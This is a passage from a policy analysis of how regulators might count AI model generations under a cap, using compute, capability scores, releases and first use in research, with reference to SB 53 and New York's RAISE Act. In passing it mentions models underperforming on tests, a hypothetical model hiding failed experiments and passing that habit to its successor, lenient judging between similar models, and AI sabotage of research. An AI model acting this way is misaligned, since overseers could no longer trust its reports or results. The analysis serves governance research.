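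A much stricter proposal would close this gap by counting all the computation that contributed to a model, including that used for the base model, any model that generated training data, the models that generated data for those models, and so on back to September 2021. A developer could skip this accounting only if it started from random weights and used data that provably existed before that date. The proposal also weights each operation by its numerical precision, so a 32-bit multiplication counts 1.3 times as much as an 8-bit one, whereas the Commission counts all operations equally.

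Tracing a model's full history would be very hard, since much of the text on the internet came from models whose training nobody outside their developers can examine. As with the inherited compute of merged models, the total would never fall, so a cap would again have to count only new compute. That would be the compute in a model's history that is not in the history of any generation already counted. The distilled student above would carry 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP of new compute if its parent had counted, and about 3.05 × 10^26 if it had not. The five specialists would add all of their 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A company could do this accounting for its own models, because it knows which were used to train which, and it could count outside data as zero compute.

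An inspector would still have to trust the company's records. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to check reported training compute or to detect developers who avoid a threshold through distillation or fine-tuning. Post-training is probably harder to check than pretraining. A pretraining run occupies a large cluster for months, while reinforcement learning can be split into many separate jobs, and generating a model's attempts at tasks looks much like serving customers.

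### How well compute predicts a change in behaviour

The Commission justifies the one-third line by saying it expects a model modified with that much compute to "display a significant change". It does not cite experiments showing that the change occurs at a third rather than a tenth or a half. It also acknowledges that few modifications might reach the line in 2025, and calls the test primarily forward-looking.

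The evidence on smaller modifications is mixed. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which fine-tuning mostly built on abilities that a model already had. One concluded that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities". These findings support a rule that ignores light fine-tuning. But the studies were published in 2023 and early 2024, before the reasoning techniques that made post-training such a large source of progress. In a later example from Epoch AI, $2 million of the new post-training made up for a tenfold cut in pretraining. That was only a tenth of the cost of the base model's pretraining, so a modification of that size would fall well below the one-third threshold. If the example is roughly right, the threshold is several times too high for this kind of reinforcement learning.

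Hacker and Holweg pointed to "emergent misalignment", in which even minimal fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour sharply and unexpectedly. Such a change matters as much as a jump in capability if the cap is meant to give people time to review each system. It matters much less if the cap is meant to slow the rise in capability, and counting every such case would then use up developers' allowances on models that were no more powerful than before.

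Some post-training methods need hardly any compute. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) gives the examples of knowledge editing, which rewrites particular facts in a model, and activation steering, which alters its internal signals while it runs. Developers can also improve results by letting a model compute for longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists this among four ways to reach frontier capability below a training-compute threshold, alongside fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components and enlarging an existing model. None of the regimes it compares imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses to answer.

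Compute can also overstate how much an update improves a model. A developer might use a lot of it on reinforcement learning that gains very little, or on lengthy retraining to remove dangerous knowledge. Pacchiardi and colleagues noted that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them, so the same amount of compute may have quite different effects depending on the developer's goal.

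### Other ways to size an update

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) list possible triggers for regulating companies that modify other companies' models. They judge that three of these, the compute, cost and amount of data used in a modification, would be relatively easy to measure but would need a somewhat arbitrary threshold, and that a developer could stop just below it. Chips also get cheaper, so a fixed dollar threshold would allow more training each year.

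A regulator could also measure updates by the amount of training data, which a small developer may know better than its compute. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, though, because a model can attempt the same few thousand tasks over and over, so a developer could use an enormous amount of compute on a small dataset. A regulator could look at the kind of data instead, for instance by counting any model fine-tuned on material about chemical or biological weapons, but Williams and colleagues doubted that anyone could separate such material cleanly from general biology. The kind of data would be even less useful for a cap concerned with general capability, since every developer uses data that improves coding or reasoning in every update.

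The share of weights changed depends mainly on the training method, so it is not a direct measure of how new a model is. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight a little, so a few hours of it would change close to 100 per cent. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses less compute, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so its share would be close to zero even if the model behaved very differently afterwards. Pacchiardi and colleagues also list the size of the update, meaning how far the weights have moved. That would be more informative, but they found no established link between any of these measures and the resulting change in behaviour. They warned that one method can achieve more than another with the same compute or data.

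A rule could name the techniques that count. Williams and colleagues thought this worked fairly well for some risks, such as when a modifier tampers with a model's safety features, but a list of techniques doesn't show how extensively a developer has used them and goes out of date as new ones appear. Afdideh and colleagues catalogued 48 techniques and found that even "fine-tuning" has no settled meaning. It can mean retraining every weight, retraining some of them or training a small add-on. They classify each technique by what it changes, its goal, the data it needs, how long the change lasts, how much of the model it affects and the type of model. An inspector could use these criteria as a form for describing an update, but they don't determine whether the update is big enough to count.

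Naming techniques would also encourage relabelling. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how companies that use high-risk AI systems might adjust prompts instead of fine-tuning so that they can argue they have not substantially modified the system, even when the effect is the same. The boundary of the model is also unclear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the Commission's guidelines never clearly define an AI model, which leaves it uncertain when someone has modified one. If a developer puts three specialised models behind one product name and replaces one, the regulator needs to know whether the baseline is that model or all three.

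Two other measures better reflect what a modification does. One, included in Williams and colleagues' table, is the "compute-equivalent gain", the extra training compute that would have raised the original model's test scores as much as the modification did. In Epoch AI's example, the developer would have had to spend about $180 million more on pretraining to get the same result, nine times the $20 million it had spent. The change would have been very large under a rule that counted equivalent compute, but small under one that counted actual compute. However, a regulator can work out the gain only after testing the finished model, and Williams and colleagues considered it hard to measure and interpret.

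Hacker and Holweg proposed keeping the one-third line and adding a "consequence scan", a structured assessment of a modification's risks. A company would become a provider if its modification crossed the line or if the scan found major risks. This makes sense for safety duties because it catches small changes that do serious harm. It would be a poor way to count generations, because two assessors could reach different answers about the same update and a developer could not be sure in advance whether the update would use up its allowance. The scan could still be used to decide which uncounted updates deserve a closer look.

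### A study that would test the threshold

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a way to test whether a measure such as compute predicts changes in behaviour. For one technique at a time, researchers would choose measures that describe it, vary them systematically, and apply the resulting modifications to a set of models. They would then compare each model's scores on a broad range of abilities before and after. The regulator would set a threshold from these measures only if they predicted the changes well enough. In the worked example, quantisation, researchers would store models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and measure how much their abilities changed.

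A succession cap needs the same experiment on reinforcement learning and continued pretraining, using models much closer to the frontier. Researchers could take one base model and add training worth 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 per cent of its original compute, with several runs at each level because two runs of the same recipe can give different models. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) makes this argument about systems that companies retrain repeatedly, where one checkpoint does not describe the next version. The results would show how often a large change in the model uses less compute than a given threshold and how often a trivial change uses more. They could also show that no single percentage works, in which case a regulator might set a lower threshold for reinforcement learning than for other training.

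The frontier companies could do much of this without new training runs, because they already have old checkpoints and records of the compute used for each. Outside researchers would need access to both. Testing does not always require much compute. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* found that a full audit of recipes like the ones it examined takes minutes to hours of compute, though frontier models would need more.

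If the study supported a lower line, at 5 per cent, a developer that doubled a model's compute would use up about 14 generations, so the yearly allowance would have to be much larger than one or two to let ordinary development continue. The results would also become outdated once the rule was in force. Without a cap, developers choose their methods for many reasons, but under one they would look for the methods that gain the most ability per counted FLOP. A regulator would therefore have to repeat the study regularly and give more weight to the most efficient methods than to the average.

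## Counting jumps in measured capability

A compute rule rests on the assumption that a given amount of training changes a model by a roughly predictable amount. A regulator could drop that assumption by testing each new model and counting it as a new generation when its results differ enough from the baseline model's. A company could then train as much as it liked, and only a large enough change in test results would count against its limit.

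Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two direct measures of how much an altered model differs from the original, and they also discuss proxies such as compute. One measure compares the models' broad abilities, and the other compares their answers question by question. The researchers suggest that either measure could help decide when an altered model should count as a new one under the AI Act. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

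### Distance between capability profiles

A capability profile is a short list of scores, one for each broad ability. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, began with 14 abilities taken from research on human and artificial intelligence. To make testing less burdensome, they cut the list to four: searching for relevant information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning abstract concepts, and reasoning with numbers and logic. Testers label each question with how much of each ability it demands. A model's score depends on the share of questions it gets right at each level of difficulty.

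To compare a new model with its baseline, Pacchiardi and colleagues take the difference in each ability, ignore the sign, and add the differences up:

d = |N₁ − B₁| + |N₂ − B₂| + |N₃ − B₃| + |N₄ − B₄|,

where N is the new model's score and B the baseline's. They also consider using only the largest of the four differences. They prefer the sum because it reflects changes in every ability and because successive changes add up. Suppose one update raises a model's search score by one level and the next raises its reasoning score by one level. The sum gives a distance of 1 for each update and 2 for both together. The largest difference gives 1 for each update and still 1 for both together, so the second update seems to have added nothing.

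The distances between successive versions add up to the total distance only if later updates affect different abilities or push the same ability in the same direction. If one update raises reasoning by a level and the next lowers it again, the steps add up to 2 although the model is back where it started. When the condition holds, a regulator can total the changes a developer has reported without testing the old baseline again. A regulator who always tests against the last counted generation can stop a developer from splitting one large change into small ones with either formula, so the distances don't need to add up for that purpose. The stronger reason for using the sum in a succession cap is that it reflects broad progress. A model that gains one level in all four abilities scores 4 under the sum but only 1 under the largest difference, the same as a model that gains one level in one ability.

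Both formulas count a loss in capability the same as a gain. That makes sense under the AI Act, where a badly degraded model may also need new paperwork, but it works poorly under a cap. GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, scored about 15 points below GPT-5.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model. A rule that ignored the sign would count this weaker model as a bigger step than any of OpenAI's advances that year. A cap meant to slow the rise in capability should add up only the gains. Unlike a compute rule, such a cap would not count against a developer who removes dangerous knowledge from a model.

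Four broad scores can also hide a narrow improvement. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that profiles suit a regulator who wants a model to count as distinct when its behaviour changes across many tasks, not when it improves at only a few. But if a cap is meant to delay models that can run AI research, a large gain in that skill could matter more than a small gain in all four abilities. The regulator would then need to add AI research to the profile as a fifth score.

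### Agreement on individual answers

Two models can have the same profile and still get different questions right. Pacchiardi and colleagues' other measure detects this. It is called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA), and Goel and colleagues introduced it in 2025. Testers give both models the same multiple-choice questions and record the probability that each model assigns to each option. CAPA is then

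κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the observed agreement on one question, testers multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. They then average over all the questions. If each model puts all its probability on one option, this is simply the share of questions on which they choose the same option. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. If the models' average probabilities for the correct option are p₁ and p₂, and every question has k options, it is

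p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (k − 1).

The first part covers questions that both models get right, and the rest covers questions on which they happen to make the same mistake.

The correction matters a great deal for accurate models. Two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time on four-option questions have a chance agreement of about 0.65. If they give the same answer to 90 per cent of questions, κ is about 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement, so they are fairly similar. Two models that are each right 95 per cent of the time have a chance agreement of about 0.90. If they also give the same answer to 90 per cent of questions, κ is about −0.03, so they are no more alike than two unrelated models of that accuracy. A regulator would count a model as new when κ fell below a chosen threshold.

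CAPA and the profile distance can give opposite results. Suppose a model gets the easiest 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right. After an update it also solves the next 40 in order of difficulty, and its other 960 answers stay the same. κ is then about 0.93, so CAPA shows little change, although the model now solves harder questions than before. If a company instead retrained a model from scratch to the same standard, its profile might stay the same while many of its answers changed.

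Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the profile, partly because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can do. CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions, so a regulator would have to choose between a narrow set that doesn't represent the model's behaviour and an impractically large one. The profile also fits a cap that is meant to slow the rise in capability. CAPA is better suited to a cap that gives people time to review each system, because reviewers need to know whether what they learned about the old model still holds for the new one. CAPA is least convincing on open-ended work, such as writing a program or running an experiment, which frontier models increasingly do. The standard version requires multiple-choice questions, and nobody had tested the extension to open-ended answers when Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote.

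Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for either measure. They argue that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one, so the choice belongs to policy and law. They add that a regulator would want to know how many altered models each possible threshold would catch, but they did not have that data. They give one technical reason for having a threshold. A model with some randomness in its answers will answer some questions differently from one run to the next, and the threshold has to be high enough that this variation alone doesn't exceed it.

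### A five-point rule applied to OpenAI's models

Public test results can supply some of the missing data. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number, on a scale that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single number is cruder than a profile, because a gain in one ability can offset a loss in another, but the index covers a long series of real releases.

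The table lists each OpenAI model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro that outscored all the company's earlier models. The rises come from the index as Epoch AI published it in mid-2026. The last column gives the scores as of 1 September, after Epoch AI updated the index.

| Model | Release | Score, mid-2026 | Rise over previous record | Rise over last counted generation | Score, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
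| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.00 | – | – | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 150.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 153.75 | 3.27 | 3.75 | 153.31 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 154.72 | 0.97 | 4.72 | 155.07 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.85 | 1.13 | 5.85 (counts) | 156.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 156.22 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 156.49 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 157.91 | 1.69 | 2.06 | 158.55 |
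| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 158.63 | 0.72 | 2.78 | 158.67 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.29 | 2.66 | 5.44 (counts) | 161.71 |

Suppose a rise of five points starts a new generation. If the regulator compares each model with the previous record, none of OpenAI's models counts, because the largest step is 3.3 points, even though OpenAI's best score rose by 11.3 points in eight and a half months. If the regulator compares each model with the last counted generation, only GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.5 Pro count. No cap existed for OpenAI to evade, but its frequent releases still kept every step small.

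The choice of a five-point threshold matters less than one might expect. Over the same period, a rule with a fixed baseline would have counted four generations at a threshold of two points, three at three points, two at four points and one at six points. These totals are the same whether the regulator uses the mid-2026 scores or the September ones.

The dates are much less stable. In the September scores, GPT-5.2 Pro rose from 154.72 to 155.07, which puts it over the five-point line and makes it the first counted generation in place of GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out eight weeks later. GPT-5.5 Pro is still second. This makes no difference under a limit of two generations a year, but under a 90-day minimum interval it determines whether OpenAI broke the rule, because GPT-5.5 Pro came out 77 days after GPT-5.3 Codex and 133 days after GPT-5.2 Pro.

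Scores routinely shift because Epoch AI refits its index as it adds benchmarks and models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99, 153.43 and 153.06 in three versions of the index. Meta's Muse Spark fell by two points between mid-2026 and September, which is 40 per cent of the threshold. GPT-5.5 Pro led the index in mid-2026, 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, but was 0.8 points behind it in September. A rule that counted every new record as a new generation would therefore have counted Claude Fable 5 only under the later scores. It would also have counted new generations very often, since the median leader has held the top place for only about seven weeks.

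The regulator would also have to decide how sure it needs to be. Epoch AI's September scores come with 90 per cent confidence intervals, and GPT-5.2 Pro's runs from 153.0 to 157.2. If the regulator goes by the best estimate, the first new generation after GPT-5 is GPT-5.2 Pro, in December 2025. If it requires the whole interval to be above 155, the first is GPT-5.4 Pro, in March 2026. A developer under a cap would argue for the stricter standard, which would have given OpenAI another twelve weeks before a release counted as a new generation.

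A five-point rule also counts generations faster when progress speeds up. If we apply it to the best model from any company as of September, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023, the next generation would be o1-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model, 18 months later. Four more would follow in the next 19 months: o1, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro. A compute rule would have missed part of this acceleration, since GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The main advantage of measuring capability is that it captures progress from any source.

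As with compute, counting any large jump as one generation would reward a developer for saving up improvements. The regulator could instead count a generation for every full five points gained since the baseline. An allowance of two generations a year would permit an average gain of ten points a year, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured at the frontier since September 2024. This would slow progress by a little under a third, and drafters could set the allowance to match the pace they wanted.

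### Late results and unreliable scores

A developer planning a run can predict the score only loosely from past progress, even though the index has risen steadily. Epoch AI's trend puts a record-setting model released on 1 January 2027 at about 170, with a 90 per cent prediction interval from 166 to 176. That range is twice as wide as the five-point threshold.

Testing checkpoints during training would give earlier warning. A company could stop or slow down when a checkpoint came close to the threshold, and an outside evaluator could see the same results. The final score would still be uncertain, because later reinforcement learning can raise it sharply. Public indexes such as Epoch AI's could not provide this warning, because they mostly cover models already on sale.

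Fixed tests also become less useful as scores approach 100 per cent, because large improvements become hard to distinguish from small ones. A model that goes from 60 to 80 per cent on a benchmark halves its errors and gains 20 points, but one that goes from 98 to 99 per cent halves its errors and gains only one point. Testers therefore have to add harder questions. Burden and colleagues aimed for a method that would stay relevant for only about two years. But changing the test can change old models' scores, as it does in Epoch AI's index, and so change the date of a past generation. A regulator could limit the problem by requiring developers to keep each counted model in working order, so that testers can run it and the new model on the same questions on the same day. Once a model had counted, later revisions would not undo the count.

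The scoring method can affect a model's measured capability more than the model itself does. In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR gave figures of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring. If a cap counted a new generation each time the horizon doubled, the lowest and highest figures for this one model would be more than four generations apart. Results also depend on how much computing a model may use on each question. A workable rule would have to fix the effort setting, the time limit and the treatment of disputed answers in advance, and developers would then optimise their models for those conditions.

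A low score is weaker evidence of a model's capability than a high one, because the model may underperform or its developer may arrange for it to do so.

### Ability that comes from outside the weights

A regulator cannot test a model's weights alone, because some software has to pass in the questions and collect the answers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* proposes defining a model as the trained parameters and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them, and a system as one or more models, an interface and the configuration that connects them. Under this definition, a company's standing instructions to a model, the documents it can look up, and an AI agent's memory and tools are not part of the model. A LoRA adapter is part of the model, because it consists of trained parameters and cannot work alone.

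Pacchiardi and colleagues draw the line in much the same place. Better prompts, scaffolds (programs that organise a model's work, sometimes across several copies) and picking the best of many generated answers can all raise test scores without changing the model. A capability rule could therefore record a jump when, by this definition, there is no new model. Training a model to use a tool does change it, even if a scaffold could have provided the same tool.

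OpenAI's Pro models show how much this could matter. The company released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the same days as their Pro versions. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 one score whether it runs at low or high effort, but scores the Pro version separately. If the Pro versions use the same weights and simply compute for longer, a regulator might leave them out. GPT-5.3 Codex would then be the only counted generation between GPT-5 and the end of July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month, would not count under either method, even though OpenAI had to delay its full rollout under pressure from US authorities. It would miss the line by about 0.2 points in the September scores if the Pro versions were left out, and it scored slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro if they were included.

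One solution is to test every model with the same scaffold and a fixed amount of computing. This would tie the count to the weights, but it would miss progress from better tools, and a model built around its developer's own software might do badly in the shared scaffold. The alternative is to test each model in the strongest system available. Burden and colleagues lean this way on the related question of how general a model is, since they think assessors should consider the components around it. But under a cap, an outside company could build a better scaffold for an existing model and push it over the threshold, using up the developer's allowance.

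Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) count a wider range of changes. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, they treat a model's history as a sequence of checkpoints, each produced by an intervention on the one before. Interventions include new prompts as well as further training, so an instruction to reason step by step produces a new checkpoint. This approach is useful for explaining why a chatbot's behaviour changed, but it would not work as the basis for a cap, because companies can rewrite a chatbot's standing instructions whenever they like.

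What a regulator should test depends on the purpose of the cap. If the aim is to slow the rise in what AI can do, the regulator should test the strongest available system, because AI affects the world through whole systems, not bare weights. It would then be limiting the growth of capability as a whole, and "model generation" would be a misleading name for what it counted. If the aim is to limit the number of new models, the regulator should test them with the standard scaffold and accept that some progress will go uncounted.

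### Changes in disposition

Unlike its capabilities, a model's dispositions are its tendencies, such as how readily it flatters a user, refuses a request or cheats on a task. Pacchiardi and colleagues raise the possibility that dispositions can change, and the risk can change with them, while capabilities stay the same, but they do not measure a case. They suggest adding a profile of dispositions to the profile of capabilities, but leave the details to future work.

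Ciaperoni and colleagues define behavioural shifts in a way that a regulator could adapt. They choose a behaviour, measure it with a score such as the rate of refusals, and call any change above a set threshold a shift. In their invented example, a medical chatbot recommends urgent help in 85 per cent of emergencies. The figure rises to 90 per cent after fine-tuning and falls to 20 per cent after a new prompt. With a threshold of ten percentage points, only the fall counts as a shift. They compare each version with the one just before it, so slow drift over many updates could go uncounted, as it would under a capability rule with a moving baseline.

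This gap is most serious if the worry is what one model passes to the next. Suppose a company trains its research model further, and the model then scores the same on every ability test but is more willing to hide failed experiments. Under a capability rule, this change would not count. The altered model could then write training data for its successor and grade the successor's answers, and its new habit could affect both.

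Adding dispositions to the count would be harder than adding another ability. To combine them in one sum, the regulator would have to decide how many levels of reasoning equal a ten-point change in the refusal rate, so separate thresholds would make more sense. For abilities, the regulator can count gains and ignore losses. It is harder to judge whether a change in disposition is an improvement, because a model that refuses more often may be safer or merely less useful. A developer that cut its model's rate of deceiving users from 20 per cent to 5 per cent would also cross a ten-point threshold, and a cap should not penalise that improvement. Testers can measure only the tendencies they have thought to look for.

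Close agreement between an old model and its successor does not guarantee safety either. Goel and colleagues, as cited by Pacchiardi and colleagues, found that a model grades another model's work more generously when the two models' answers are more alike. A rule that ignored every successor closely resembling its predecessor would therefore exempt the cases where the old model is likely to be the most lenient judge of the new one.

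## Counting releases and a model's first use in AI research

A regulator could count the times a developer puts a model to use instead of relying on its size or test scores. The two that matter most are when outsiders first get access to the model and when it first helps the developer's own researchers. Each happens on a particular date, and an inspector can look for it in contracts and access logs without estimating compute or running tests.

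Counting has to begin with a model's use because training produces too many models. Engineers save checkpoints mainly to resume a run after hardware fails. A 90-day run with a checkpoint every six hours produces 360, each almost identical to the one before. If every checkpoint counted as a generation, a developer would use up any reasonable allowance on the first day. The developer could also lower its count by saving less often, but each failure would then lose more work and evaluators would have fewer intermediate versions to test.

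### California's release trigger

Most existing AI laws apply only once a model is released, which has a public date and is when people outside the company become exposed to the model. Even the EU, which distinguishes models by pretraining run, exempts models that a company uses only for research before they reach the market. A California law requires developers to document their training data each time they offer the public a generative AI system or a substantial modification of one. The state extended this approach to frontier models in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

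SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the operations the developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Renting a model to a single bank therefore counts as deployment, but lending it to a government institute for testing does not.

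The report has to give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. These reports could serve as a public log of release dates for a cap on releases. They would be less useful for deciding which releases were new generations, because they don't have to include the training compute, the date training ended or any older model the developer started from. The law also doesn't space releases out, since a developer can publish the report on launch day.

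SB 53 defines twelve terms, but not "new" or "substantially modified." Each large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a report. One company could use compute as its measure and another test scores. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report substantial modifications, but they don't have to publish a framework, so they need not disclose how they interpret the phrase.

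A large developer must follow the framework it writes, but it can rewrite that framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is tolerable in a disclosure law, where the worst result of a lax definition is a missing document, but in a succession cap it would let each company set its own rate limit.

An update can make a released model a frontier model for the first time by pushing its total compute past 10^26 operations. If a developer releases a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations and then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the updated version crosses the threshold and needs a report. Whether later versions need one will depend on how the developer interprets "substantially".

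From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions of what a frontier model is and who counts as a frontier developer every year. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify it. A cap would need a definition that passes the same tests. The review may improve the state's definitions of these terms, but the department can only make recommendations to the legislature.

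### New York's RAISE Act

New York has copied most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, found that it closely follows SB 53. The amended text, from the New York State Senate, has the same trigger and the same meaning of "deploy", and it also leaves "substantially modified" undefined.

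| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Public report due | On or before deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Same |
| Who decides what is "substantially modified" | The developer, in its framework | The developer, in its framework |
| Can the regulator make further rules? | No general power | Yes |
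| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator agrees to |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The rulemaking power could matter for a cap because New York's new oversight office, part of the Department of Financial Services, could perhaps use it to define a substantial modification. California would probably need another statute to do that. New York also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement names the company, its owners and its contacts, and the company renews it at least every two years. A regulator could use it to identify whom a cap binds, but it doesn't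 list the company's models.

The amendments also removed some provisions that could have been useful for a cap. The original Act counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, however little compute its training used. The amended wording excludes most distilled models. This suits a cap better if the company has also released the parent model, but if it keeps the parent internal, customers get much of the parent's ability through the distilled model while the count stays at zero.

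The original Act also prohibited releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required an annual outside audit. Cooley notes that both provisions have been removed. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a third state, Illinois, has a similar law (SB 315) that takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent compliance audits.

### Two models called Mythos Preview

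Tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran on one Anthropic model are a good reason not to assume that a new name means a new model, even though that is the simplest reading of a law that leaves "new" undefined. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In February, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both went well beyond that trend.

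AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are practice networks for attackers. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps to complete. In April the earlier checkpoint finished all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer checkpoint, tested a month later, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

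Ten attempts is a small sample. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45 per cent, two sets of ten would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The result on Cooling Tower is harder to put down to luck. As AISI pointed out when it published the April results, its ranges lack active defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so a success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-defended network. Still, the two checkpoints seem to have differed in a way that a reviewer would want to know about, and both had the same public name.

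The shared name has also confused researchers. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on a cybersecurity version of its index. Some people had argued that the model was no better than GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI thought this was partly because there were two versions. One was an "early" internal checkpoint, and the other was a much stronger April version that went to the participants in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. These may be the same two checkpoints that AISI tested.

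A cap that counted names would count one generation here. Under SB 53's wording, the count would depend on how Anthropic's own framework describes a substantial modification. Counting names can also give too many generations, since OpenAI's Pro versions may be the same weights run for longer.

### What happens before release

Anthropic considers Mythos Preview too powerful for general release, according to Shah. A cap that counted only general releases would never have counted it, although it was among the strongest models of its time and outside organisations were using it. SB 53's definition of "deploy" is better for such cases because it includes giving a model to a few chosen partners, unless they receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it.

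Neither kind of release rule would have counted the early checkpoint while it was still inside Anthropic. The attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents also happened during a company's own evaluation, not in a product. The months before release matter most if the worry is handovers.

A cap on releases could even lengthen this period. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months and uses each one to help build the next. Without a cap, it might sell all four in a year, since customers pay for better models. If the cap allows one release a year, the company sells one model and uses the other three only internally. It develops new models as fast as before, but the public and outside researchers see only a quarter of them, and the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about grows.

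SB 53 addresses internal use, but through reporting requirements. A large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risk before using a model extensively inside the company. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular, confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements to answer opponents' concerns. Reports of serious safety incidents must state whether the incident involved internal use, so the state will learn of some unreleased models after an incident.

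New York's regulator has set quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Neither state requires developers to report that they have started using a new model internally. If a developer started using a model the day after one summary was due, it could use that model to help develop its successor for almost three months before the next summary was due, and that summary would only have to describe the risks.

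A bill before New York lawmakers would come closer to recording a model's first use in AI research, the event that matters for handovers. According to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, RAISE Act 2.0 would require quarterly reports on AI-run research and annual outside safety audits. A senior officer would have to certify the company's filings, and fines would run up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. Quarterly reports would arrive too late to stop a handover, but they would record which models do research, and a regulator would need that record to count first uses.

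### A minimum age for models that do research

A cap could count first uses directly, for example by letting a company start using at most two new models a year in its research. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a rule that also restricts first use but requires no counting. Companies could use a model for AI research and development only if it had finished training some months earlier, and the group's best guess was nine months. The other three options it offered were a temporary pause, limits on how companies divide their compute, and a ceiling on risk.

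The group wants to delay the point at which AIs could sabotage research, and it gives two further reasons for the rule. First, companies usually use a model internally before selling it, and the rule would probably reverse that order. If a new model could not be used for AI research, its developer would have a strong reason to sell it straight away. The public would then get access to each model before it worked on a successor, and society would have more time to respond. Second, the rule has most effect if AI begins to improve itself quickly, so people who doubt that this will happen lose little by accepting it.

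If the length of task that the best model can complete doubles every year, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about 60 per cent as long as the newest model can, and a company loses fairly little by using it for research. If the length doubles every three months, the nine-month-old model can handle tasks only an eighth as long. With the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated for hacking tasks, the fraction would be about a quarter.

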